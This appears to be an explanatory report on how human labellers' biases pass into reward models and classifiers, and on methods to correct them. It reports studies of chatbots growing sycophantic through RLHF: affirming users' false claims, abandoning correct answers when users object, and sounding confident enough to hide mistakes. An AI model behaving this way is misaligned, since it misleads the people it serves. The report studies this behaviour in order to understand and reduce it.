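Some labels come from AI rather than from the labeller. In September 2026, Cox reported that vendors had dismissed several people working on OpenAI's models for secretly using AI. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Another, who shared what appeared to be a termination letter, had used AI for "a little boost" and said they took no joy in the work. The vendor Mercor said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

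Cox also says that reviewers look for labellers using AI by watching for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished very quickly. Their instructions forbid them to use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable. Most of these clues work best on written answers, and reviewers have no writing to inspect when a labeller pastes two responses into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends.

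The number of dismissals is a poor guide to how common AI use is, because reviewers may miss people who use AI and accuse people who merely write in a similar style. Cox relied on a few anonymous contractors and internal documents, which don't give a rate either.

Repeating questions wouldn't necessarily expose the use of AI either. If a chatbot gives the same answer each time, a labeller who follows it will look unusually consistent. A developer who kept only the most consistent labellers could therefore favour those who had stopped making their own judgements.

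Deliberate sabotage can look equally consistent. The contractor who told Cox they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose had to judge which response was worst, and might well choose the same one again.

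## How does labeller bias get into a trained model?

A chatbot never sees the labels that shape it, so a labeller's taste for long or flattering answers has to pass through the reward model. Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score, and the chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

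chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The log-odds of a labeller preferring response A to response B are A's score minus B's score. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The formula closely resembles the Rasch model, with a second response in place of the labeller's severity. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, and those choices are the reward model's only evidence of what makes a response good.

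### A bonus that more labels can't remove

Imagine labellers who judge quality correctly but also like long answers, whether or not the length is useful:

log-odds of preferring A = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

Here b is the strength of their liking for length. The same equation can be rearranged to group everything about each response:

log-odds of preferring A = (quality of A + b × length of A) − (quality of B + b × length of B)

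This has exactly the Bradley-Terry form, with "quality + b × length" as the score. A reward model that fits the choices perfectly therefore learns quality plus a bonus for length. In the following example, b is 0.5 for every 100 words:

| | Longer response | Shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Length | 300 words | 100 words |
| Bonus for length | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Learned score** | **2.5** | **2.0** |

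The shorter response would win 62% of comparisons if people judged only quality. The bonus reverses this, so the longer, worse response wins 62% instead. If 100 people compare the two, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 53% to 72%. With 10,000 people it narrows to 61% to 63%, which makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

A reward model can learn a preference that only some labellers share. If half of them prefer longer answers and the other half are indifferent to length, the model learns a bonus for length about half as large as it would if they all had that preference. The bonus disappears only if other labellers dislike length just as strongly.

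A reward model can learn to favour longer answers even if the labellers don't care about length, so a biased reward model doesn't prove that the labellers were biased. Longer answers are often more complete, and length is easier to detect than accuracy. When the model can't determine which of two answers is correct, scoring the longer one higher may be its best way to predict the label.

The strength of labellers' preferences matters as well as their direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. It shows that a reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average if the log-odds of labellers preferring them to correcting responses are positive on average. Suppose an agreeing response wins 60% of the time against nine corrections out of ten, but only 1% of the time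 against the tenth, which is outstanding. The average log-odds are slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09), so the reward model scores corrections higher on average, although labellers chose agreement more often than not.

### Why training enlarges the bias

RLHF trains a chatbot to earn a high reward without straying too far from the model it started as. In an idealised version, which Shapira and colleagues analyse, the result is:

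new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the training. Consider a chatbot that writes a long response half the time and an equally good short one the other half. Labellers choose the long one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Training raises those odds to the power of β:

| Strength of training (β) | Share of long responses |
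|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

Labellers had only a mild preference for one kind of response, but the chatbot now gives it almost every time, because training maximises the chatbot's score rather than matching how often people preferred each kind.

Labeller bias doesn't always determine which response training favours. If the shorter response in the earlier example had a quality of 2.5, its score would be 3.0 and training would favour it despite the bonus. The effect of the bias also depends on the starting model. If a chatbot almost never accepts a user's false claim, training has very few agreeing responses to amplify.

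Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers then had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As the number of responses grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher on average, and less often on the others.

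This is good evidence that a reward model's bias predicts how behaviour will change. It doesn't show where the bias came from, because the experiment didn't examine the labels used to train those reward models.

### Dialect and stereotypes in classifiers

Classifiers are a simpler case because they learn the recorded labels directly. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that markers of African American English were correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or if its author identified as African American.

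Labeller bias could explain this, but so could the choice of posts. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes earlier research in which classifiers treated the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity because the training examples often used it as an insult. Such a classifier would flag harmless posts containing the word even if every label in its training data were correct. Similarly, if most of a dataset's posts in a dialect are abusive, a classifier could learn to flag harmless posts in that dialect.

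To isolate the labellers' contribution, researchers could collect two sets of labels for the same tweets, telling only one group of labellers about the dialect, and train a classifier on each set. Sap, Card and colleagues proposed reducing the bias by drawing labellers' attention to a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. Their figures describe classifiers from 2019, and moderation systems built on current language models may treat the dialect differently.

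In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), Davani and colleagues looked for a source of bias in labellers' beliefs about social groups. They asked American adults to rate eight groups on traits such as friendliness, then judge whether posts mentioning those groups attacked the groups' dignity. The researchers expected these stereotypes to be associated with how often people labelled posts as hate speech and how often they disagreed with other labellers. Such an association would not prove that stereotypes change labels.

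Models can pick up the habits of individuals as well as groups. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva and colleagues studied datasets in which crowd workers had written the examples. Models did better when they were told who had written each example, and often did worse on examples by people whose work was not in the training data. In 2025, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found that a model trained on ratings had learned individual labellers' habits. If the same people supply the training data and the test data, a model that copies their quirks gets a high score, and the developer may mistake this for skill at the task.

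Kern and colleagues provided more direct evidence that labels shape classifiers. They collected labels for the same tweets on different screens, and the models trained on those labels differed noticeably. However, they varied the labelling task, so their study did not test the effect of labellers' prejudices.

### What labellers reward in chatbots

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that labellers had a consistent but modest preference for longer responses, with so much variation that length alone couldn't separate chosen responses from rejected ones. According to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), RLHF greatly amplifies slight preferences like this, as the formula above predicts.

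Recent reward models don't all favour length, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, using concise and verbose solutions. One built on DeBERTa, an older language model, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them picked it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose, so it apparently penalised length.

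A confident tone is more worrying, because it can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously and hid those instructions from the labellers. The researchers also checked a subset of responses for errors. Labellers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive responses. Labellers also marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

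Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality ratings. They acknowledge that this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more confident. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a Cohere model at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways.

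People's preference for confident answers also depends on the setting. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find the features that best predicted people's choices in seven preference datasets, with length held constant. Definitive answers won 8 percentage points more often in comparisons from Reddit, but responses that asserted definitive opinions won 8 points less often in PRISM. On LMArena, a public site where users vote on chatbot responses, responses with headings, lists and bold text won 19 points more often, and those that refused a request won 31 points less often.

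*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of labellers' bias towards responses that agree with the user. The study used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also raised the chance, although no single feature changed it by more than about six percentage points.

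Agreeing with a user is often the right response, and a count of agreeable answers can't separate good agreement from bad. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to judge both how far a response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. They applied it to Anthropic's data, to votes from LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena) and to Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries:

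| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data, close to the 60% in the example above. But the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that labellers do not generally like flattery, though some datasets reward it in the wrong places.

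Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the preference carried over to a chatbot, by measuring sycophancy while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its reward model. Two forms increased: praising a text more when the user liked it, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. In a separate best-of-N test, however, using the same reward model to choose responses reduced two of the three forms measured. The reward model had learned from AI judgements as well as from human labellers.

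### Changing the data and training again

The evidence so far on what labellers prefer is mostly correlational. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of responses, but not the labels used to train a model. The same bias can appear in the labels and in a model without one causing the other, so experiments that alter the training signal provide stronger evidence.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained chatbots with a reward based only on response length. Training this way reproduced most of the measured improvement that RLHF normally brings. But because the length-based reward didn't use labels, the experiment doesn't show how much of the usual reward comes from labellers' preference for longer responses.

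Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, altered the preference data. They first rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. On average, reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of the resulting pairs. For jargon they disagreed on more than half, even though labellers had favoured it only slightly in the training data. When just one response in a training pair contained jargon, labellers chose it 54.4% of the time.

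The researchers then added pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was always rejected, and trained the reward models further. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. It fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, where the reward models had already favoured the exaggerated version less often than people did. The experiment shows that preference data can change a reward model's biases, but not that the original labels created them, because examples that penalise jargon would reduce a bias towards it whatever its origin.

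Movva and colleagues came closer to testing the original labels. LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, so the researchers relabelled the harmful examples. This improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, with no loss of overall performance. The original votes had evidently reduced safety, but the 37% figure probably overstates how much, because reversing a vote both removes the original preference from the training data and adds the opposite one.

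Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how grading criteria affect a chatbot's behaviour, using an AI judge instead of human labellers. They trained a small Llama model against criteria that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model trained on the emphasised criteria agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

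Each of these experiments covers part of the route from labeller to chatbot. To test the whole route, researchers would collect two sets of human labels for the same responses, one from people who like the feature in question and one from people who don't. They would then train a reward model on each set and a chatbot on each reward model, starting from the same model both times.

### Could the bias come from earlier training?

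Before preference training, developers pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, then usually fine-tune it to imitate example answers. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that these earlier stages contributed.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how much. They used three models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They tested whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, whether it took the user's side on matters of opinion, and whether it validated or avoided challenging people who asked for personal advice. The averages for the three models are:

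| Sycophantic responses | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Validating the user in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The example answers affected personal advice much more. OLMo 3's largest increase in sycophancy on matters of opinion, 11.7 points, came from a final training stage that used no preferences and rewarded answers a program could verify.

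These results are still compatible with amplification. If reward models favour agreement on 30% to 40% of prompts and correction on the rest, training can make a chatbot more sycophantic on the first group and less so on the second, with little change overall. Yang and colleagues found that, in all three models' data, the preferred responses activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. The preference data therefore pushed towards agreement, even where the scores hardly changed.

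The results also don't fully rule out labellers as a source of the bias. Larger chatbots that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so labellers' tastes may have reached the three models through those answers. The three models are also small, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

Pretraining can bias the reward model too, because developers normally build it from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama with identical preference data and settings. The Gemma versions gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. Labellers can't have caused that difference, since both versions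 learned from the same labels.

More preference data narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it in these experiments. But two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, possibly because their training method preserved more of the original language model. Christian and colleagues mostly tested one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?", so it's unclear from their results how much of a reward model's bias toward length, confidence or agreement comes from pretraining.

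A developer can investigate this by running the same tests before and after each stage, as Yang and colleagues did, but outsiders rarely can. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that because commercial work is closed, outsiders cannot check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its labellers received.

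## How can labeller bias be corrected?

A developer can act against bias before, during or after labelling, or when training a model on the labels. Acting early usually costs more, but it can bring in missing information, such as the views of people who would otherwise not take part. Once labelling is over, a correction can only use the labels the project already has.

### Before labelling

Recruitment can address bias that comes from the make-up of the labeller pool. The developer decides whose judgement the labels should represent, such as adult users of a product in one country, and recruits labellers from each group in proportion to its share of that population. This works only if the recruits label much as other members of their group would. It can also be expensive. If a group makes up 2% of the workers on a platform, finding 50 of its members means screening about 2,500 people.

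In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the make-up of the labeller pool affects a chatbot's replies. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, then trained some models on women's ratings and others on an equal number of men's. Replies from the models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than replies from those trained on men's. The comparison doesn't show which group's ratings were better.

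No project can match its labellers to a population on every characteristic. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, suggest giving priority to the characteristics that affect ratings most, such as race, but their evidence for race is thin. A model that predicted offensiveness ratings from the text alone was off by 0.88 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, and adding the labeller's race left the error at 0.88. Adding race, social media habits and the labeller's opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem reduced it to 0.79. A full set of demographic questions gave the same error. Asking about relevant opinions may therefore be more useful than asking for more personal details. But a developer can match labellers to a population only on characteristics for which population figures exist, and census data don't include opinions on toxic comments.

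Clearer rules reduce errors that arise when people understand the task differently. They cost little because a developer writes them once. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed that detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement. Clearer rules could also help with preference data, where Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements to unclear prompts and matters of style. A rule could say whether a labeller should prefer the shorter of two equally complete answers. Where people disagree about values, however, a rule only determines whose answer the labels will record, which doesn't remove bias.

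Training on scored examples teaches people to apply the rules to real cases. Trainees rate examples, compare their ratings with those of experts and learn the reasons for any differences. Organisational psychologists call this frame-of-reference training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined results from more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review, and concluded that this training makes ratings more accurate. Accuracy in such research usually means closeness to experts' scores, so the training can also pass on the experts' biases.

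Labellers who know the subject still need this training. ETS (2010), an American testing organisation, says that "content knowledge alone is not sufficient" for its examiners, who must also learn the scoring procedure for each test. AI projects have adopted the practice. For *MedMeta* (2026), a test of how well models summarise medical research, labellers first worked through examples that showed the correct scores and highlighted the reasons for them. The project didn't compare them with untrained labellers, so its results don't show how much the training helped.

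Training labellers costs a modest amount for a small project. For *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022), researchers paid workers for qualification rounds of up to 30 minutes, plus $4 to watch a 20-minute video. Eleven of the 15 people who started the training completed it, and the whole dataset cost about $1,400. A vendor with thousands of labellers and a new task every few days would find such training harder to provide.

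A tweet can seem more hateful after milder ones than after worse ones, so the easiest precaution is to give each labeller a separate random order. Some will then see a given tweet after milder ones and others after worse ones, so the effects tend to cancel out. Each person's label can still depend on what came before, but the order no longer biases the labels of particular tweets in one direction. Shuffling the tweets once and showing everyone the same order would leave the bias in place.

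### During labelling

Giving labellers some items twice shows how much of their disagreement is random. Suppose that labellers contradict their own earlier yes-or-no labels 15% of the time, but two different labellers disagree 35% of the time. If everyone held the same view and made random errors equally often, two labellers would also disagree 15% of the time. The other 20 percentage points must come from lasting differences between people. With enough repeated judgements, according to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers can estimate how much variation comes from ambiguous items, individual habits, group differences and changes in context. Repeating a tenth of the items adds about a tenth to the cost of labelling.

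This check assumes that people don't remember their first answer and haven't learned anything since. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) followed people who labelled attempts at social influence and found that they all became faster and felt more competent. Some changes between rounds were therefore improvements, although the groups that changed fewer labels tended to show more signs of better work. Penalising every changed label would discourage people from correcting their mistakes.

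Unlike repeated items, items with known answers can reveal errors that labellers share. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency*, a testing company's paper on exam marking, recommends known-answer items as the best way to evaluate accuracy. The answers must be trustworthy, and a handful of items gives only a rough result. A labeller who gets 18 out of 20 right scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Dismissing everyone who scores below 85% on so few items would remove many good labellers by chance.

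*Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI feedback on fiction, used several checks on its labellers. They completed a tutorial and passed a quiz on three stories that experts had already labelled. After every batch, the researchers calculated each person's agreement with others and time per story, then graded by hand the work of anyone whose figures were unusual. They discarded work that failed and had other people redo about 360 responses. Because low agreement led to hand grading instead of automatic removal, a careful labeller who disagreed with the others could still pass.

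Testing companies also watch for drift in examiners' standards. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) reports that examiners for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, score calibration sets to help control drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) studies another approach, in which examiners rescore responses from an earlier session. If responses that averaged 5.2 in March average 5.5 when rescored in August, scoring has become 0.3 points more lenient.

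Rescoring can detect drift that affects all reviewers, which the statistical adjustment of micro1's interview scores could not. Because micro1 had recordings, reviewers could have scored some March interviews again in August. They would have needed to do so without knowing the interview dates, because a reviewer who expected the agent to have improved might mark older interviews down.

Feedback can correct misunderstandings before they affect the whole dataset. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five graduate students divided French citizens' contributions to a public consultation into segments. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss difficult cases, and the fifth received a report. Average disagreement about where segments begin and end fell from 0.10 to 0.08, where 0 means perfect agreement. The researchers credit the meeting, but practice alone might have produced the same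 improvement. Discussion can also spread a confident person's mistake, so a better test would check whether the labels moved closer to known answers as well as to one another.

### Filtering out careless labellers

After labelling, a project can adjust ratings for each labeller's severity, if the labellers' work overlaps enough. It can also remove people whose labels look careless. Removing them takes little extra work, because the software needs only the labels, but it assumes that careless people's labels differ noticeably from careful people's.

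In a hypothetical example, ten people label 100 posts about a minority group. Five posts are open attacks, which every careful reader recognises. Fifteen are veiled attacks, which only members of the group recognise, and 80 are harmless. Seven labellers are outsiders, two belong to the group, and one is a spammer who answers "harmless" every time. A majority vote flags only the five open attacks.

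| Labeller | Agreement with the majority | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each outsider | 100% | 85% |
| Each group member | 85% | 100% |
| Spammer | 95% | 80% |

A manager who removes the two labellers who agree least with the majority will remove the only two who labelled everything correctly, and keep the spammer. Two of the ten labels on each veiled attack were "hostile" before this filtering and none are afterwards, so no later step can recover the minority's view.

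Average kappa would do somewhat better. The spammer would score 0, because a constant answer matches other labellers' answers only as often as expected by chance. But the group members would have the next lowest score, 0.38, compared with 0.74 for the outsiders, so a stricter filter would still remove them.

Real filters have similar weaknesses. Fleisig and colleagues, who compared three filters in 2025, also tested them on simulated spammers. All three worked well against spammers who clicked at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, average kappa and CrowdTruth missed them, perhaps because identical spammers agree with one another. MACE caught them in one dataset but not in the other.

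Fleisig and colleagues recommend using evidence from outside the labels, such as time spent on the task and test questions with unambiguous answers. In the example, a test of open attacks would expose the spammer without penalising the group members. Adding veiled attacks would also expose the outsiders' errors, but only if someone who recognises such attacks wrote the answers. If outsiders wrote them, the group members would fail the test.

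Filtering labellers by consistency may also change the outcome without improving it. In the PluriHarms data, it reportedly reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts.

### Weighting groups

Weighting keeps every labeller but counts some people's labels more than others'. Survey researchers use it when the people who answer don't match the population:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

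Suppose that a pool of 100 labellers contains 80 people from group A and 20 from group B. A chatbot's reply strikes 30% of group A and 60% of group B as harmful, so 24 people in A and 12 in B flag it, a raw rate of 36%. If the developer wants to represent a population split evenly between the groups, each label from A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each label from B gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted rate is:

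(24 × 0.625 + 12 × 2.5) / 100 = 45%

The 20 people in group B now determine half the result, which makes it less stable. The table shows how the size of the pool matters if the proportions stay the same:

| Labellers in the pool | Labellers in group B | 95% confidence interval for the weighted rate | Effect of one person in B changing their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 21% to 69% | 10 points |
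| 100 | 20 | 33% to 57% | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 41% to 49% | 0.25 points |

The interval for 25 people is approximate, but it is clearly too wide to be useful. Even the pool of 100 gives an estimate only about as precise as one from 62 people recruited evenly from both groups. Many datasets have just five labels per item. If one of the five comes from someone in group B, weighting gives that person half the vote, even if that person makes a mistake or has an unusual opinion.

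Weighting also works only if the people in group B who joined the pool resemble those who didn't. If the pool contains only young members of group B, who find the reply harmful, and older members would find it harmless, giving the young members more weight increases the error.

The choice of population is a value judgement. If group B makes up 10% of a country, the national rate is 33%. If half the chatbot's users belong to group B, the rate among users is 45%. If the reply is about group B and the developer thinks its members should decide, the rate is 60%. A company that blocks replies above 40% would allow this one using the national rate and block it using either of the others. All three rates come from the same labels, so the labels can't show which one is right to use. Using the raw 36% doesn't avoid the choice, because that figure depends on who happened to be recruited.

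### Copying labels from under-represented groups

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted weighting to training data in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies labels from under-represented groups until the proportions match the population's. For example, if each tweet has six labels from group A and three from group B, but the population is evenly split, dividing each group's population share by its share of the labels gives weights of 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the developer keeps A's labels as they are and copies each of B's once, which gives each tweet six labels from each group. When the scaled weights aren't whole numbers, the developer rounds them, so the match is approximate.

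Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets, using 12 of each tweet's 15 labels, chosen at random. They invented two types of labeller, A and B. If half the real labellers had called a tweet offensive, for example, type A might do so 30% of the time and type B 70%. This is a shift of 20 percentage points in each direction, and they tested shifts from 5 to 30 points. They then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on balanced data, on two unbalanced versions with too few labels from type B, and on a version that PAIR had corrected.

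The main measure was calibration, or how closely the model's predicted probability matched the share of people who flagged a tweet. For offensive language, the unbalanced data made calibration worse, and more so as the two types grew further apart. PAIR brought calibration close to its level with balanced data. Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions hardly differed between the versions. A yes-or-no prediction usually changes only when the probability crosses 50%, so a correction from 36% to 45% improves the estimate but leaves the yes-or-no prediction the same.

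PAIR brought no clear benefit for hate speech, which appeared in only about 17% of the labels. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech combined with the design of the simulation, but their measure of calibration probably contributed too. For example, if no real labeller called a tweet hateful, a shift of 20 points means that type A flags it 0% of the time, because the rate can't fall below zero, and type B flags it 20% of the time. The balanced data then have a rate of 10%, but the calibration formula compares the model's prediction with the original 0%. A model that learned the balanced data perfectly would therefore look badly calibrated, while one trained on too few labels from type B would look better.

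This problem doesn't arise for tweets that between 40% and 60% of the real labellers flagged. When Eckman and colleagues repeated the experiment on those tweets, PAIR performed much like the balanced data for both offensive language and hate speech. The result is encouraging, but in the simulation, group membership caused all the systematic differences between labellers, and the researchers knew everyone's group. Real groups overlap much more, and people don't always describe themselves truthfully. PAIR also can't add opinions that nobody in the pool expressed. It requires no new labels, but the developer needs reliable population figures and the same details about each labeller.

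### Predicting each labeller

Another option is to train a model to predict each labeller's label and then combine the predictions. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tried this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled, with about three labels per post. The model used the same layers to process text for every labeller, but a separate final layer to predict each person's label. The final label was the majority vote of the 18 predictions.

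This model achieved an F1 score of 59.5 at predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. F1 is higher when a model finds more of the hateful posts and raises fewer false alarms. This model took 22.3 minutes to train, and the majority-label model took 20.5. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes. Their score was lower, at 53.5, because each could learn from only one person's labels.

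On a second dataset, of emotions in Reddit posts, the method beat the standard model for only two of six emotions. Some of the 82 labellers provided fewer than 100 labels. Among the 53 who provided more than 1,000, the method did better on four of the six, although most differences were small. The method therefore suits projects where a few people each label many items better than those where thousands of people each label a handful.

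The predicted votes can also help identify the model's mistakes. On the Gab posts, they were much more divided when the model's verdict was wrong than when it was right, so a company could send divided cases to a human moderator. However, if the company takes the majority of the predicted votes, a minority that was outvoted in the labels will usually be outvoted again.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups labellers who tend to agree and models each group, which reduces the data needed from each person. On several subjective tasks, this outperformed both majority labels and models of individuals, and it used fewer resources than modelling everyone separately. But the method may not give a small minority its own group, and it may group people together because they share a careless habit.

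Fleisig, Abebe and Klein tried to predict how the people targeted by a comment would rate it. One of their models predicts which group a comment targets, and another predicts a person's rating from the text and that person's answers to questions about demographics and online experience. Using these answers reduced the average error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69. For the average rating given by members of the targeted group, the error fell from 0.76 to 0.59.

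These gains may not carry over to new people. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one labeller, so most sets identified a single person. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model can use such unique descriptions as if they were ID numbers, and they conclude that it needs examples of a person's own labels to predict their other labels well. But adding explicit ID numbers made Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's predictions worse, possibly because their language model handled descriptions better than numbers. In a check of 100 comments, their first model exactly identified the targeted groups in only 58, so the system may often predict the opinions of the wrong people. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such predictions can't replace recruiting members of minority groups.

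### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a developer decide whose predicted opinions count. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict how each labeller would rate any comment, using the text, the person's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to.
2. Choose the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men, or a jury with more Black members for comments about Black people.
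3. Draw labellers at random to fill the seats, predict their ratings and take the average.
4. Repeat step 3 with 100 different juries and use the median result.

Repeating the process with different juries of the same make-up reduces the influence of any one unusual juror and shows how often the verdict would change. The software can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse a decision.

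Gordon and colleagues evaluated jury learning on a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. In predicting individual ratings of new comments, jury learning had an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes a single prediction for everyone. The improvement was largest for Black labellers, whose error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used only labellers' demographic groups had an error of 0.81, so much of the gain came from learning how individuals rate.

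The researchers then asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of them. The labellers behind the original dataset were 74% white, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members. On average, 13.6% of the juries' verdicts differed from the standard model's. Some of these changes may have come from the new model rather than the new juries. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also running jury learning with juries that matched the make-up of the original labellers.

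A different verdict isn't necessarily better, because someone could use the method to exclude a group or fill a jury with racists. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that others can object. They also warn that a company might blame the jury for decisions that remain the company's responsibility.

### Reward models that keep disagreement

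A standard reward model gives each response one score, which hides how people disagree. If four people rate one response 4, 4, 4 and 4 and another 1, 1, 7 and 7, both average 4. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a model that predicts a distribution of scores. On data with several ratings per response, the model's predictions matched the spread of human ratings better than single scores did, and they had two or more peaks more often where people were more polarised.

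Pairwise choices alone don't contain enough information to learn such distributions fully. If two responses differ by one point on average, and people's scores for each are fairly similar, the higher-scoring response might win 75% of the time. Doubling both the gap and the spread of scores would leave that percentage unchanged, so the choices can't distinguish between the two cases. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels, which fix the scale but require extra work from labellers.

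A developer can also train several reward models whose scores split in the same proportions as labellers' preferences. If 70% of labellers prefer response A, about 70% of the models should score it higher. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that a fairly small set of models is enough in principle. The size of the set depends on how much error the developer will accept, not on the number of labellers. However, finding a perfect set can be computationally very hard.

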